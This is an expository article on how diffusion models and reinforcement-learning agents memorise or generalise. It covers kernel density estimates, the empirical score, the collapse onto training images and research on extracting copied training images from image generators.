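# What diffusion models and reinforcement-learning agents learn: density estimation, memorisation and generalisation

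## What does it mean to fit a density or a policy nonparametrically?

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images, sound, video or protein structures by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. The idea dates from 2015 and became popular in 2020. *Diffusion and Flow Matching* (Bertrand and Massias, 2026) ranks diffusion and its close relative flow matching as the state of the art for all these kinds of data. A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that acts in an environment, such as a game or a robot's workplace, and receives rewards. Training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely.

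Training turns a finite set of examples into a probability distribution, over images for a diffusion model and over actions for an agent. The network might learn a compact rule that no longer depends on any single example, or it might behave much as if it had stored every example and produced each output by blending the closest ones. Statisticians call a fit parametric if it has a fixed set of adjustable numbers, and nonparametric if they build it from the examples themselves. A neural network is parametric by construction because its set of weights is fixed in size, but some theorists hold that it can still behave like a nonparametric fit.

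### Adding noise and taking it away

Take a clean data point x₀, for instance a photograph written out as a long list of pixel values. Noising adds a random number from a bell curve (a Gaussian) to every entry:

x = x₀ + σε

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise and σ is the noise level. At small σ the photograph looks grainy, and at large σ it is no longer visible. Some systems also scale down the photograph's pixel values as they add noise. This adds a constant to the formulas, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out, but changes nothing essential.

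During training, the computer picks an image x₀ and a noise level σ, adds the noise to get x, and has the network estimate x₀ from x. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error. Any function that makes this estimate is called a denoiser. The estimate cannot be perfect, because many clean images could have produced the same noisy one. In *Denoising*, Milanfar and Delbracio (2024) expand the squared error, set its derivative to zero and find that the best possible estimate is E[x₀ | x], the average of all the clean images that could have produced x, weighted by their probability given x. Averaging different images blurs them, so at high noise even the best denoiser's output is blurry. This is one reason generation takes many steps. The program starts from pure noise, changes it slightly, lowers σ and repeats, often hundreds of times.

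The direction of each move comes from the score. Write p_σ(x) for the density of the noised data, the function that gives the probability of landing near each x. The score is the gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log p_σ(x), and it points towards more probable data. Tweedie's formula ties it to the best denoiser:

∇ log p_σ(x) = (E[x₀ | x] − x) / σ²

The equation holds because the density p_σ is an average of Gaussian bumps, one centred on each possible clean point. The slope of a bump at x equals its height there times (x₀ − x)/σ². Adding up the slopes and dividing by the total height gives the average of (x₀ − x)/σ² over the clean points that could have produced x, which is the right-hand side.

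The best estimate of the clean point is the noisy point plus a correction towards regions of higher density. The denoiser can therefore be computed from the score, and vice versa. *Tweedie Calculus* (2026) stresses that we can compute the best estimate without recovering the distribution of the clean data. Bertrand and Massias add that predicting the noise instead of the image is equivalent in theory, as is flow matching, which learns a velocity. Results about one version carry over to the others.

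### Acting for reward

An agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state. Its policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment onwards, usually discounted for delay. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), the discount factor is 0.99 per step, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, which gives the quicker route a slightly higher return.

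Policy-gradient methods improve the policy by trying it out. The simplest is REINFORCE. It runs the policy, records what happened, and then changes the policy's parameters θ after each action by

Δθ = η G ∇ log π(a | s)

where G is the return that followed the action, η is a small step size, the gradient is with respect to θ, and a discount factor is left out for simplicity. The gradient is the direction that makes the chosen action more probable, so each action gets a push in proportion to how well things turned out. Suppose a policy has one adjustable number per action, converts these numbers into probabilities by the usual exponential (softmax) rule, and currently gives "left" and "right" equal chances. With η = 0.1, trying "left" and getting a return of 2 raises its probability from 0.50 to about 0.55. A return of 4 would raise it to 0.60, and a return of −2 would lower it to 0.45. In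 practice programmers often subtract a baseline, roughly the return that is normal for that state. Actions that did better than usual then go up and the rest go down, and the estimates become less noisy.

Imitation learning doesn't use rewards. Someone demonstrates the task, and the program learns to reproduce the demonstrated actions. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning with states as inputs and actions as labels. Murphy points out that a policy that errs little in the demonstrator's states may err a great deal in the states its own mistakes lead to.

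Imitation learning assumes that the demonstrated action is the right answer. Reinforcement learning provides no right answers, only the actions the agent happened to try and the rewards that followed. Offline reinforcement learning falls between the two. It works from a fixed set of recordings, but these include rewards, so it can make use of mediocre behaviour. An imitation learner could plausibly come to act like a table of stored answers, but we need separate evidence to conclude the same about an agent that trains on reward.

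### One bell curve or five

A parametric fit of a single Gaussian to the five measurements 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10 has two adjustable numbers, the mean and the standard deviation, which come out at 5 and about 3.7. The measurements can then be discarded. The fitted curve peaks at 5, even though the nearest measurement is two units away.

A kernel density estimate (KDE) puts a small Gaussian bump on every measurement and averages the bumps:

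p̂(x) = (1/5) × [bump at 1 + bump at 2 + bump at 3 + bump at 9 + bump at 10]

The width h of the bumps is called the bandwidth. With h = 1, the estimate is 0.002 at 6, in the middle of the gap, where the single Gaussian gives 0.103. At 2, inside the lower cluster, the estimate is 0.177 and the Gaussian gives 0.077. The estimate has two humps, although nobody specified that number. However, computing it requires keeping all five measurements, and its shape depends heavily on h. With h = 0.1 it has five spikes, and with h = 10 it has one broad hump, wider than the single Gaussian.

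We draw a new number from this estimate by picking one of the five at random and adding Gaussian noise of width h. This is the same as noising a training point with x = x₀ + σε, where σ = h. So the density of a noised training set is a kernel density estimate whose bandwidth is the noise level.

Five points on a line are an easy case because each has only one coordinate. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels is a single point with 196,608 coordinates, and Bertrand and Massias note that, by standard theory, the number of examples needed to estimate a density grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. If so, no photo collection is large enough, and a plain kernel density estimate of photographs should either copy the training images or blur them.

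### Averaging stored outputs

The same trick works for predictions. Suppose the file holds pairs, each an input xᵢ with an output yᵢ. For a new input x, weight every stored output by the closeness of its input and take the average:

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

This kernel-weighted average is called the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, after the two statisticians who published it separately in 1964. A variant keeps only the k nearest neighbours in the sum.

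A kernel-weighted average becomes a denoiser when each stored example serves as both input and output and h = σ. Suppose the clean data are the five numbers above, all equally likely, and the noisy reading is 4. At σ = 1, the weights favour 3, then 2, and the average is 2.79. At σ = 0.3, nearly all the weight is on 3, so the average is 3.00, a stored example. At σ = 3, all five numbers have appreciable weight and the average is 3.16. If the five numbers really are the whole distribution, Bayes' rule produces exactly these weights, so the kernel-weighted average is exactly E[x₀ | x]. Tweedie's formula then converts it into the empirical score, which is the score computed as if the training examples were the whole distribution.

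A nonparametric policy stores situations as inputs and actions as outputs. For example, a driver's log might have five entries, at 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10 metres from an obstacle, where the driver braked only at the three shorter distances. If braking is recorded as 1 and not braking as 0, the average gives the probability of braking. With h = 1, this probability is almost exactly 1 at 4 metres, 0.50 at 6 metres, and close to 0 at 7 metres. *Models Parametric Analysis via Adaptive Kernel Learning* (2025) notes that the stored outputs can also be vectors or whole probability distributions, which covers robots with several joints and agents with many possible actions.

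A strict lookup table, with one entry per state, would have no action to return at 4 metres. The kernel-weighted average fills in between entries, and people who call a policy a lookup table usually mean this looser kind. But the average can be a bad action. If half the drivers in a log swerved left around an obstacle and half swerved right, the average steering angle points straight at it. The same kind of averaging causes the denoiser's blur, but the consequences here are worse. Storing a probability for each action avoids the problem.

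### Two meanings of "nonparametric"

Researchers use "nonparametric" in two senses, sometimes within the same text. In one, a nonparametric fit is the function that minimises the training objective out of all possible functions, whether or not the network can represent it. Bertrand and Massias, for example, solve for the minimiser "over all measurable functions". Murphy describes methods that "first solve (nonparametrically)" for the best policy within a set distance of the recorded behaviour, and only afterwards fit a network to the solution.

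"Nonparametric" can also describe an estimator that keeps its data, like the kernel density estimate or the kernel-weighted average. Murphy uses the word this way for an agent whose internal state is a record of everything it has observed, and notes that such models take a lot of time and space.

For a diffusion model trained with squared error on a finite training set, the two meanings coincide, because the unrestricted optimum is the kernel-weighted average of the training examples. For policies, they differ. The optimum in Murphy's example is the recorded policy with each action's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its expected return (a "reward-tilted" distribution). That formula need not include any stored examples, so a proof that some reinforcement-learning objective has a nonparametric optimum does not show that the trained agent looks up stored examples.

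### Copying and generalising

Memorisation means reproducing training examples, or following one stored example closely, instead of producing something new. Bertrand and Massias give a common test for generated data, which counts a sample as memorised if its distance to the nearest training example is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. The fraction and the measure of distance are conventions. The test flags about 99 in 100 draws from the five-number estimate with h = 0.1.

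Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, split generalisation into novelty, the degree to which outputs are not copies of training data, and fidelity, how well outputs match the true distribution. A generative model needs both to generalise. A program that emits pure noise has perfect novelty but no fidelity, and one that replays its training set has high fidelity but no novelty. Bertrand and Massias list diversity as a separate requirement, though a model that produces only one kind of picture also fails to match the distribution. Yi, Sun and Li (2023), in *On the Generalization of Diffusion Model*, had earlier proposed measuring generalisation by the mutual information between generated data and the training set. Used alone, this measure would give the noise program a perfect score, because mutual information is zero when the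 two are independent.

Measuring novelty and fidelity separately is harder than defining them. In supervised learning, a gap between performance on the training set and performance on held-out data signals overfitting. Marion and Wu tried the analogous comparison while training diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They measured how far the distribution of generated images was from that of the training images and from that of held-out images. The two distances stayed nearly identical even as the model went from generating novel images to copying training images. The training and held-out images come from the same source and have similar distributions, so a model that reproduces the training set is also close to the held-out set.

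An exact fit to the training data is less of a problem in supervised learning. Marion and Wu recall that large networks can fit even randomly assigned labels perfectly, yet the same kind of network predicts new cases well when the labels are true. The labels determine the function's values only at the training inputs, so a function can match every label and still predict well at the other inputs used for testing.

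A denoiser is trained like a supervised model, with x as the input and x₀ as the label, but its objective determines the best output at every x, not just at a finite list of points, because Gaussian noise can carry any training image to any x. The loss cannot reach zero, since the noise always leaves some uncertainty about the original image. A model that minimises the loss has the score of the noised training set, and sampling from that score gives near-exact copies of training images.

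For an agent, generalisation means success in situations it was not trained on. Murphy separates new states within a familiar environment from new environments, such as a freshly generated level of a video game. Both tests are closer to those in supervised learning, because the input is new but the correct output may be an old one. The braking policy above relies almost entirely on its nearest entries and still brakes at 4 metres, a distance that appears nowhere in the log. Returning a stored image counts against a diffusion model, but repeating a stored action may be correct for a policy, so signs of memorisation in an agent do not by themselves count against its ability to generalise.

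## What would a perfectly trained diffusion model generate?

A perfectly trained diffusion model would generate copies of its training images. This follows from the training objective, whatever the architecture, provided the network can represent any function and training reaches the lowest possible loss. The proof is short and gives an exact formula for the network's output, which we can compare with the outputs of real networks.

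### The lowest possible loss

Take n training images x₁, …, xₙ, each a list of d numbers. At noise level σ, the training loss of a denoiser D is its squared error, averaged over the images and over the noise:

L(D) = (1/n) Σᵢ E‖D(xᵢ + σε) − xᵢ‖²

The noisy image xᵢ + σε lands near a point x with a probability density proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²). Writing the average over the noise as an integral over x gives

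L(D) ∝ ∫ Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) ‖D(x) − xᵢ‖² dx

If D can be any function at all, its value at one x places no restriction on its value at another, so we can minimise the sum separately at every x. The derivative with respect to D(x) is zero when Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) (D(x) − xᵢ) = 0, which means

D*(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The best denoiser is therefore the kernel-weighted average from the five-number example, where wᵢ is again the probability that the noisy image x came from xᵢ.

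The density of the noised training set, p̂_σ, is the kernel density estimate with bandwidth σ. Differentiating its logarithm gives

∇ log p̂_σ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ (xᵢ − x) / σ² = (D*(x) − x) / σ²

The right-hand side is the score that Tweedie's formula gives for D*, so the score computed from D* is exactly the empirical score. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026) derives the same identity for a network that predicts the noise instead of the image.

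To generate an image, the program follows this score while lowering σ. In a common deterministic sampler, a step from σ to a smaller σ′ moves x to

D*(x) + (σ′/σ)(x − D*(x))

so the gap between the noisy point and the estimate shrinks in proportion to the noise. With fine enough steps, this turns draws from the kernel density estimate of bandwidth σ into draws from the one of bandwidth σ′. As σ goes to zero the bumps narrow to points, and every run ends on a training image. Each image comes up about equally often.

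### Two training points

Suppose the training set consists of two numbers, −1 and +1. The two weights share the factor exp(−(x² + 1) / 2σ²), which cancels, and the best denoiser is

D*(x) = (e^(x/σ²) − e^(−x/σ²)) / (e^(x/σ²) + e^(−x/σ²)) = tanh(x/σ²)

At x = 0.5 and σ = 1, the weights are 0.73 on +1 and 0.27 on −1, and the estimate is 0.46. With σ = 0.3, the estimate rises to 0.99997. The reading is 0.5 from +1 and 1.5 from −1 in both cases, but at the lower noise level a noisy −1 would very rarely produce it.

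Suppose the sampler starts at x = 0.5 with σ = 1 and halves the noise at every step. The first step moves x only to 0.48, because the estimate there is 0.46, which is not yet close to either training point. At σ = 0.5 the estimate rises to 0.96 and x moves to 0.72. From then on the estimate is 1 to several decimal places, and x moves to 0.86, 0.93 and 0.96, halving its distance to the training point at 1 each time. A run that starts at a negative x ends at −1 in the same way.

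The estimate always lies between −1 and +1 because it is an average with positive weights. Likewise, the best denoiser for photographs can only output a weighted average of training images, which blends many images when the noise is high and reduces to a single one when it is low.

### Stopping before the noise is gone

Programmers usually stop the sampler slightly above σ = 0, because the score grows without limit near zero. A sampler stopped there returns training examples with some noise left on them, not new images. With the two training points, a program that stops at σ = 0.3 returns numbers scattered around −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Li, Chen and Li (2024), in *A Good Score Does not Lead to A Good Generative Model*, prove the general statement and illustrate it with CIFAR-10 photographs. They show a row of originals, a row of the same images with Gaussian blurring,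 and a row of output from a sampler that uses the exact empirical score. The last two rows are both recognisable, slightly degraded copies of the first.

If sampling stops much earlier, while the weights are still spread over many images, the result is a training image plus so much noise that nobody can tell which image it was. Removing the remaining noise in one step with D* produces the average of all the candidates, which is a blur. The average would look like a clean new photograph only if the candidates were very similar, which would require a very dense training set.

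### The noise level at which one example takes over

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, work out how dense, using methods from statistical physics. They assume that the network has learned the exact empirical score, and find that generation passes through three stages. At first the noisy image has no particular content. Then it settles into a broad class, such as pandas or seashores. Finally, at a moment they call the collapse, it settles on a single training image.

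Their argument for the moment of collapse compares the volume filled by noisy versions of the training images with the volume filled by noisy versions of all real images. When the dimension d is large, the length of a Gaussian noise vector is almost always close to σ√d, so the noisy versions of a training image fill a thin shell around it. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wright, 2026) uses the same picture. While σ is large, the n shells overlap and cover the whole region where noisy versions of real images lie, so the training set is as good as the true distribution. Once σ is too small for the shells to fill that region, they separate, and a noisy point belongs to only one of them.

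For data whose coordinates are independent Gaussians with standard deviation τ, we can do the calculation by hand. The volume that a Gaussian of variance v typically fills in d dimensions is proportional to v^(d/2). The n shells have a total volume proportional to n σ^d, and the noised true distribution has one proportional to (τ² + σ²)^(d/2). Setting them equal gives the noise level of the collapse:

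σ_C² = τ² / (n^(2/d) − 1)

This is the formula of Biroli and colleagues in the notation used here. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, which gives a σ_C of about 12τ. A single training example therefore starts to dominate while the noise is still about 12 times as large as the variation in the data. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are strongly correlated, so the collapse happens at lower noise.

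Having σ_C = τ requires n = 2^(d/2) examples, about 33,000 in 30 dimensions and 10^462 in 3,072. Physicists therefore study such estimators with n = exp(αd), where α is a fixed growth rate (Merger and Goldt write P = exp(αN)). If n grows more slowly than exponentially, the collapse moves to the very beginning of generation as d increases. Merger and Goldt add that the threshold varies within a dataset, and that isolated examples are more likely to be copied than crowded ones.

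Biroli and colleagues also tested the prediction on networks trained on 2,000 ImageNet pictures at two small sizes and on 200 pictures from LSUN, a collection of scenes. They duplicated half-finished images, let the two copies continue with different random noise, and measured how often both ended on the same training image. They also recorded when the nearest training image last changed. Both measurements gave a collapse time close to the one predicted by the volume argument. The training sets had to be this small because, with more images, the networks could not represent the sharp empirical score at low noise. The experiments confirm the timing of the collapse in networks that memorise, but they do not show whether a network trained on an ordinary amount of data collapses at all.

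Choosing a better bandwidth does not avoid the problem. *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions* (Biroli and Mézard, 2024) studies the kernel density estimate at a fresh point from the true distribution. For Gaussian data of unit variance and α = 0.1, which corresponds to 164 examples in 51 dimensions, many examples contribute as long as the bandwidth is above about 1.37. Below that, the few nearest examples supply nearly the whole estimate, and its value depends heavily on which examples were sampled. In the cases the paper analyses, the bandwidth that brings the estimate closest to the truth in KL divergence lies in this lower range, so even the best estimate depends mostly on a few neighbours.

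### How fast can any method learn a density?

The kernel density estimate might simply be a poor method. Statisticians measure the difficulty of the task itself with a minimax rate, which is the speed at which the error of the best possible method falls with n on the hardest density in some class. Oko, Akiyama and Suzuki (2023), in *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators*, computed it for diffusion models. They measure error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For densities with smoothness s, roughly the number of derivatives that remain under control, they prove that a diffusion model's error is at most of order

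n^(−s/(2s+d))

up to logarithmic factors, and that no method whatever can improve on this exponent for the whole class.

Halving the error therefore takes 2^((2s+d)/s) times as much data. With s = 2, this factor is 2^17, or about 131,000, in 30 dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions it is 2^1538, a number with 463 digits. Only extreme smoothness would help. If s were as large as d, the factor would be 8, but the density would need thousands of well-behaved derivatives. Oko and colleagues acknowledge that their rates still suffer from the curse of dimensionality.

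A minimax rate describes the worst case. It implies that some smooth densities in 3,072 dimensions are impossible to learn from any realistic sample, but the distribution of photographs need not be one of them. Bertrand and Massias report that about 10,000 training images are enough in practice for a diffusion model to produce good new ones. If both the theorem and this observation are right, photographs must be far easier to learn than the worst case, and the networks must somehow exploit what makes them easier. We can't learn what that is from the rate, which assumes only smoothness.

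The rate also doesn't show whether a model copies its training data. In the textbook formula that Biroli and Mézard quote, the best bandwidth for squared error is proportional to n^(−1/(d+4)). The resulting bias shrinks as the square of the bandwidth, or n^(−2/(d+4)), which is the same exponent that Oko and colleagues find for s = 2. A plain kernel density estimate, which can only output noisy training examples, therefore learns at the same optimal rate.

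Li and colleagues' main objection to the convergence literature rests on this kind of observation. Many theorems state that a model's output distribution is close to the true one if the average error of its score is small. Li and colleagues prove that the empirical score meets this condition when there is enough data. The theorems therefore guarantee a distribution close to the true one even for a model that only generates blurred training examples.

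The objection is weaker when data are abundant. At the best bandwidth, the number of training examples within one bandwidth of a typical point grows as n^(4/(d+4)), ignoring constants. In one dimension this number soon becomes large, and nobody would call a draw from the estimate a copy of any one example. With 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, the expression equals 1.01. So for images, Li and colleagues are right that closeness and novelty are separate requirements, although the sample sizes at which the theorems guarantee closeness are out of reach for images.

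### Data on a low-dimensional surface

Most arrangements of 3,072 pixel values look like static, and many researchers assume that real images lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions. If the data lie on a flat k-dimensional plane, the noise has a part along the plane and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part adds the same amount to the squared distance from x to every training image, so it cancels out of the weights. The empirical score then behaves as it would in k dimensions, and k replaces d in the formula for the collapse.

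*Analysis of Diffusion Models for Manifold Data* (2025) reaches this conclusion using statistical physics. The number of examples needed to prevent the collapse grows as e^p, where p is the dimension of the manifold. Oko and colleagues likewise obtain better rates for data on a low-dimensional plane.

With 50,000 examples and k = 30, σ_C falls from 12τ to 0.97τ. This is a large improvement, but a single example still dominates while the noise is about as large as the variation in the data, long before any fine detail is visible. Postponing the collapse to σ = 0.1τ would take about 10^30 examples with k = 30, whereas 50,000 would almost be enough with k = 5. Because the sampler continues towards zero noise, it passes σ_C for any finite n, so low dimension only delays the collapse onto a training image.

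Experiments support this. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) reviews the work on this point and concludes that models using the empirical score fail to generalise on datasets of realistic dimensionality. Its theory places the threshold where the mutual information between the model's observation and the original image equals log n. For Gaussian data, this gives the collapse formula again. The paper's models avoid the collapse by restricting the observation for each pixel to part of the noisy image, so they no longer use the empirical score.

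Real data vary more in some directions than in others, so the collapse can be gradual. *Losing dimensions* (2024) describes how a diffusion model loses its capacity to vary along one independent direction after another as training data become scarce. The most prominent features stop varying first, followed by finer details, until the output is close to an exact copy of a training example.

The manifold can help in another way if the model does not learn the exact empirical score. In *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Shen, Hsieh and He (2026) argue that good new images require coverage rather than an accurate density. Coverage means that every patch of the surface above a certain size receives at least a fixed fraction of its probability under the true distribution. A list of N training examples achieves this only for patches of radius N^(−1/k) or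 more, because smaller patches may contain no example. They prove that a model with an accurate score at high noise and only a coarse one at low noise can cover patches down to a radius of about N^(−β/4k), where β measures the smoothness of the surface. When β is greater than 4, these patches are smaller than those the training examples can cover.

The proof treats generation as two operations. The high-noise part smears out the training set, which needs relatively few samples because smoothed distributions are easy to estimate. The low-noise part moves each smeared point to the nearest place on the surface. This requires learning where the surface is, but not how probability is distributed along it, and the location of a smooth surface is much easier to learn than the distribution.

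For N = 50,000, k = 30 and β = 8, the patch radius falls from 0.70 to 0.49, ignoring constants, which is a modest gain at a realistic sample size. The theorem also assumes that the low-noise score comes from a class of functions chosen to behave like a projection onto a surface. It does not establish whether real networks stay in such a class or go on to learn the empirical score, which depends on architecture and training.

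### The true score loses on the training set

The training loss pulls in the other direction. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) compares the loss of the empirical score with that of the true score, the one a modeller actually wants. Because the loss is a squared error and the empirical score minimises it at every x, the gap between the two is exactly the average squared difference between them:

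loss(true) − loss(empirical) = E‖∇ log p̂_σ(x) − ∇ log p_σ(x)‖²

with x drawn from the noised training set. The gap is positive whenever the two scores differ.

For example, suppose the data are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, and σ = 0.1. The true best denoiser shrinks x slightly towards zero and leaves an average squared error of 0.0099 per coordinate, on both training images and new ones. Below the collapse, the empirical denoiser recovers a training image from its noisy version with almost no error. For mixtures of well-separated clusters, *Provable Separations* proves that the gap between the true and empirical scores is at least of order d/σ² at low noise, unless the number of examples is exponential in d. An optimiser that keeps lowering the training loss of a sufficiently flexible network therefore moves the network away from the true score.

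The remaining question is how flexible the network must be. *Provable Separations* constructs a network that approximates the empirical score to accuracy ε with roughly proportional to n weights, because there are n bumps to represent. For the true score, it constructs a network whose size grows as ε^(−d/2β) and does not depend on n, where β is now the smoothness of the density. On this basis, the paper describes the true score as compact and argues that the empirical score needs a network that grows with the sample.

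Both statements are upper bounds, so they prove that networks of these sizes are large enough but don't rule out smaller ones. The network for the true score is also "compact" only when the data are low-dimensional. With d = 3,072, β = 2 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 10^768 weights for the true score, but only on the order of the number of images for the empirical score. Taken literally, the bounds imply that memorising photographs takes fewer weights than learning their true distribution. The true score may still need fewer weights for real image distributions, but that would depend on structure in the images beyond smoothness.

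A firmer difference between the empirical and true scores is their steepness. With training points at −1 and +1 and σ = 0.1, moving x from −0.01 to +0.01 changes the empirical denoiser's estimate from −0.76 to +0.76. *Provable Separations* proves that the steepest slope of the empirical score grows as 1/σ⁴ when the training points are well separated, while the true score of a Gaussian distribution has a bounded slope at every noise level. A network that can only represent gentle slopes cannot reproduce the empirical score at low noise, however many weights it has.

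Experiments in the same paper partly support the theory. On synthetic clusters in 32 dimensions, copying increased with network size and decreased with training-set size, as expected. With 3,200 examples, copying was also reduced by narrower networks and by stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights that keeps slopes gentle, but with 10,000 examples strong weight decay only did harm. When the network had a fixed 12 million parameters, copying became rarer as the dimension rose, even though the loss gap grows with dimension and should have favoured memorisation more strongly. The paper attributes this to high-dimensional data being harder to replicate, which means the difficulty of fitting the empirical score outweighed the benefit.

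In the same paper, 74% of the outputs from a diffusion transformer trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images counted as copies. Removing the 20% of attention heads (components that combine information from different parts of an image) that contributed least at low noise, and then training a little more, lowered this to 69%. Removing heads at random lowered it to 67%, but gave worse image quality than targeted removal.

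### Networks that could memorise and do not

Oko and colleagues prove that a network learns well if it minimises the training loss among networks of limited size. They note that earlier work assumed an almost perfect fit to the empirical score, which leads to an error of order n^(−1/d) in Wasserstein distance (the average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other). Assuming the data are smooth cannot improve that figure, because the model reproduces its sample. The network in their theorem does better because it is too small to fit the sample perfectly.

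Up to logarithmic factors, the network in their theorem has n^(d/(2s+d)) non-zero weights. For images, with s = 2 and d = 3,072, the exponent is 0.9987, compared with 1 for the memorising network in *Provable Separations*. A practitioner would therefore have almost no room to prevent copying by limiting the network's size.

Practitioners don't impose such a limit either. Diffusion networks often have many more weights than training images, and they can memorise. The transformer with 5,000 images did so, and in Marion and Wu's experiments a network with a fixed number of weights first generated new images and only later copied its training set. Limited capacity can explain novelty in small networks or with very large datasets, but it cannot explain why a network that can memorise produces new images for a long part of its training.

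Both Biroli and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues attribute the novelty to smoothing. The network learns a smoother function than the empirical score, so at low noise several neighbouring training images influence the output instead of one. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training with flattened weights, which reduced copying while keeping image quality high. They caution against flattening the weights too much, because distant training images then contribute and the output no longer looks like a photograph. To generate novel, realistic images, the network's error must be large enough to blur the differences between neighbouring training images but small in the directions that lead away from realistic images. The loss function does not reward such an error, since the empirical score always has a lower loss.

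## When do real diffusion models copy their training data?

Real diffusion models copy when their training set is small, when an image occurs in it many times, or when a prompt picks out a single image. Otherwise, they rarely copy. A perfectly trained model would produce a copy in every run, but researchers who wanted copies from large image generators had to search where copies were most likely.

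### Extracting images from large models

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known search for copied training images, in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. They mainly tested Stable Diffusion v1.4, a public text-to-image model with 890 million weights and 160 million training images. They used the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated training images as prompts and generated 500 images per prompt, 175 million in all. Different starting noise should produce different images, so if at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical to each other, they suspected a copy and compared it with the training images.

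A generated image counted as a copy if the root-mean-square difference between its pixel values and those of a training image was within 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, saving an image as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. Ninety-four images met this threshold, and inspection by eye brought the total to a little over 100, or roughly one for every 3,000 prompts.

For Imagen, a private Google model with 2 billion weights, Nasr and colleagues tried only the 1,000 most-duplicated images and recovered 23. That rate can't be compared directly with the rate for the top 350,000, because the top 1,000 are easier to extract. A second test gives a better comparison: they picked out training images unlike any others, and recovered 3 of 500 from Imagen but none of 10,000 from Stable Diffusion. They attribute the difference to Imagen's larger network, longer training and smaller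 dataset.

They also trained 16 networks without prompts, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and generated about a million images. A fixed distance threshold failed here because any two images of plain blue sky are close to each other, whether or not one is a copy. So they compared each generated image's distance to its nearest training image with its average distance to the 50 nearest. This test found copies of 1,280 training images, 2.5% of the dataset.

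Later work found copies that a comparison of whole images can miss. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, describes "template verbatims", in which most of a training image reappears but part of it varies. He extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd and Midjourney v4, and found that template verbatims occur even in systems trained on deduplicated data. Di, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, compare the foreground and background of each image separately. They found that partial copies, especially of foregrounds, survived methods that edit a network's weights to remove memorised images.

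These counts are lower bounds. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier extraction relied on outside help, such as known captions, a searchable training set or several specially trained models. Di and colleagues still used Stable Diffusion v1.4, a 2022 model, because nobody had compiled a set of memorised images for newer models. The published counts are therefore weak evidence of how often current image generators copy their training data.

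### How many images can a network memorise?

To find out when a diffusion model mostly produces copies, Gu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained EDM, a strong 2022 design, on CIFAR-10 training sets of different sizes. They generated 10,000 images from each network and counted an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. With all 50,000 training images, they found no copies at any point in training. They found almost none with 10,000 or 20,000, and noticeably more with 5,000 or 2,000. When they trained ten times longer, over 90% of outputs were copies with 1,000 training images, but a network trained on 5,000 still failed to reproduce most of them. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) reports that training time matters even for very large networks, which generalise before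 they start to memorise.

The zero for 50,000 images is compatible with the extraction results. Nasr and colleagues recovered 232 and 301 training images from two published networks trained on all of CIFAR-10, using about a million samples from each. At that rate, 10,000 samples would contain only about three copies. The one-third test also misses copies of any image that occurs twice in the training set, because such a copy is equally close to both occurrences. CIFAR-10 contains thousands of near-duplicates.

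Gu and colleagues define a network's memorisation capacity as the largest training set for which at least 90% of its outputs are copies. For CIFAR-10 images, the capacity was about 1,000 at their full size of 32 by 32 pixels, a little over 4,000 at 16 by 16, and about 8,000 at 8 by 8. Making the network two and a half times as wide raised the full-size capacity to about 5,000, while adding depth raised it only up to a point. So a network follows the kernel formula when the training images are few and small, and departs from it well before the training set reaches a normal size.

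A model can both memorise and generalise, to varying degrees. Stable Diffusion produces mostly new images and a few copies, and many of Gu and colleagues' networks produced many of both. Yoon, Choi and colleagues, who introduced the one-third test, argue in *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize* that memorisation and generalisation are mutually exclusive, but this is true by definition only of a single image. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) reports a subtler mixture, in which networks become relatively closer to their training images than to held-out ones as training continues and the networks grow, but do not become less similar to the held-out images.

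### Two networks with no training image in common

A low copying rate does not show that a network has learned the true distribution. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) used a more direct test in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*. They removed duplicates from CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, and drew two sets of equal size with no image in common. They trained one network on each set, generated images from both networks using the same starting noise, and compared the images. They repeated this with sets ranging from 1 to 100,000 images.

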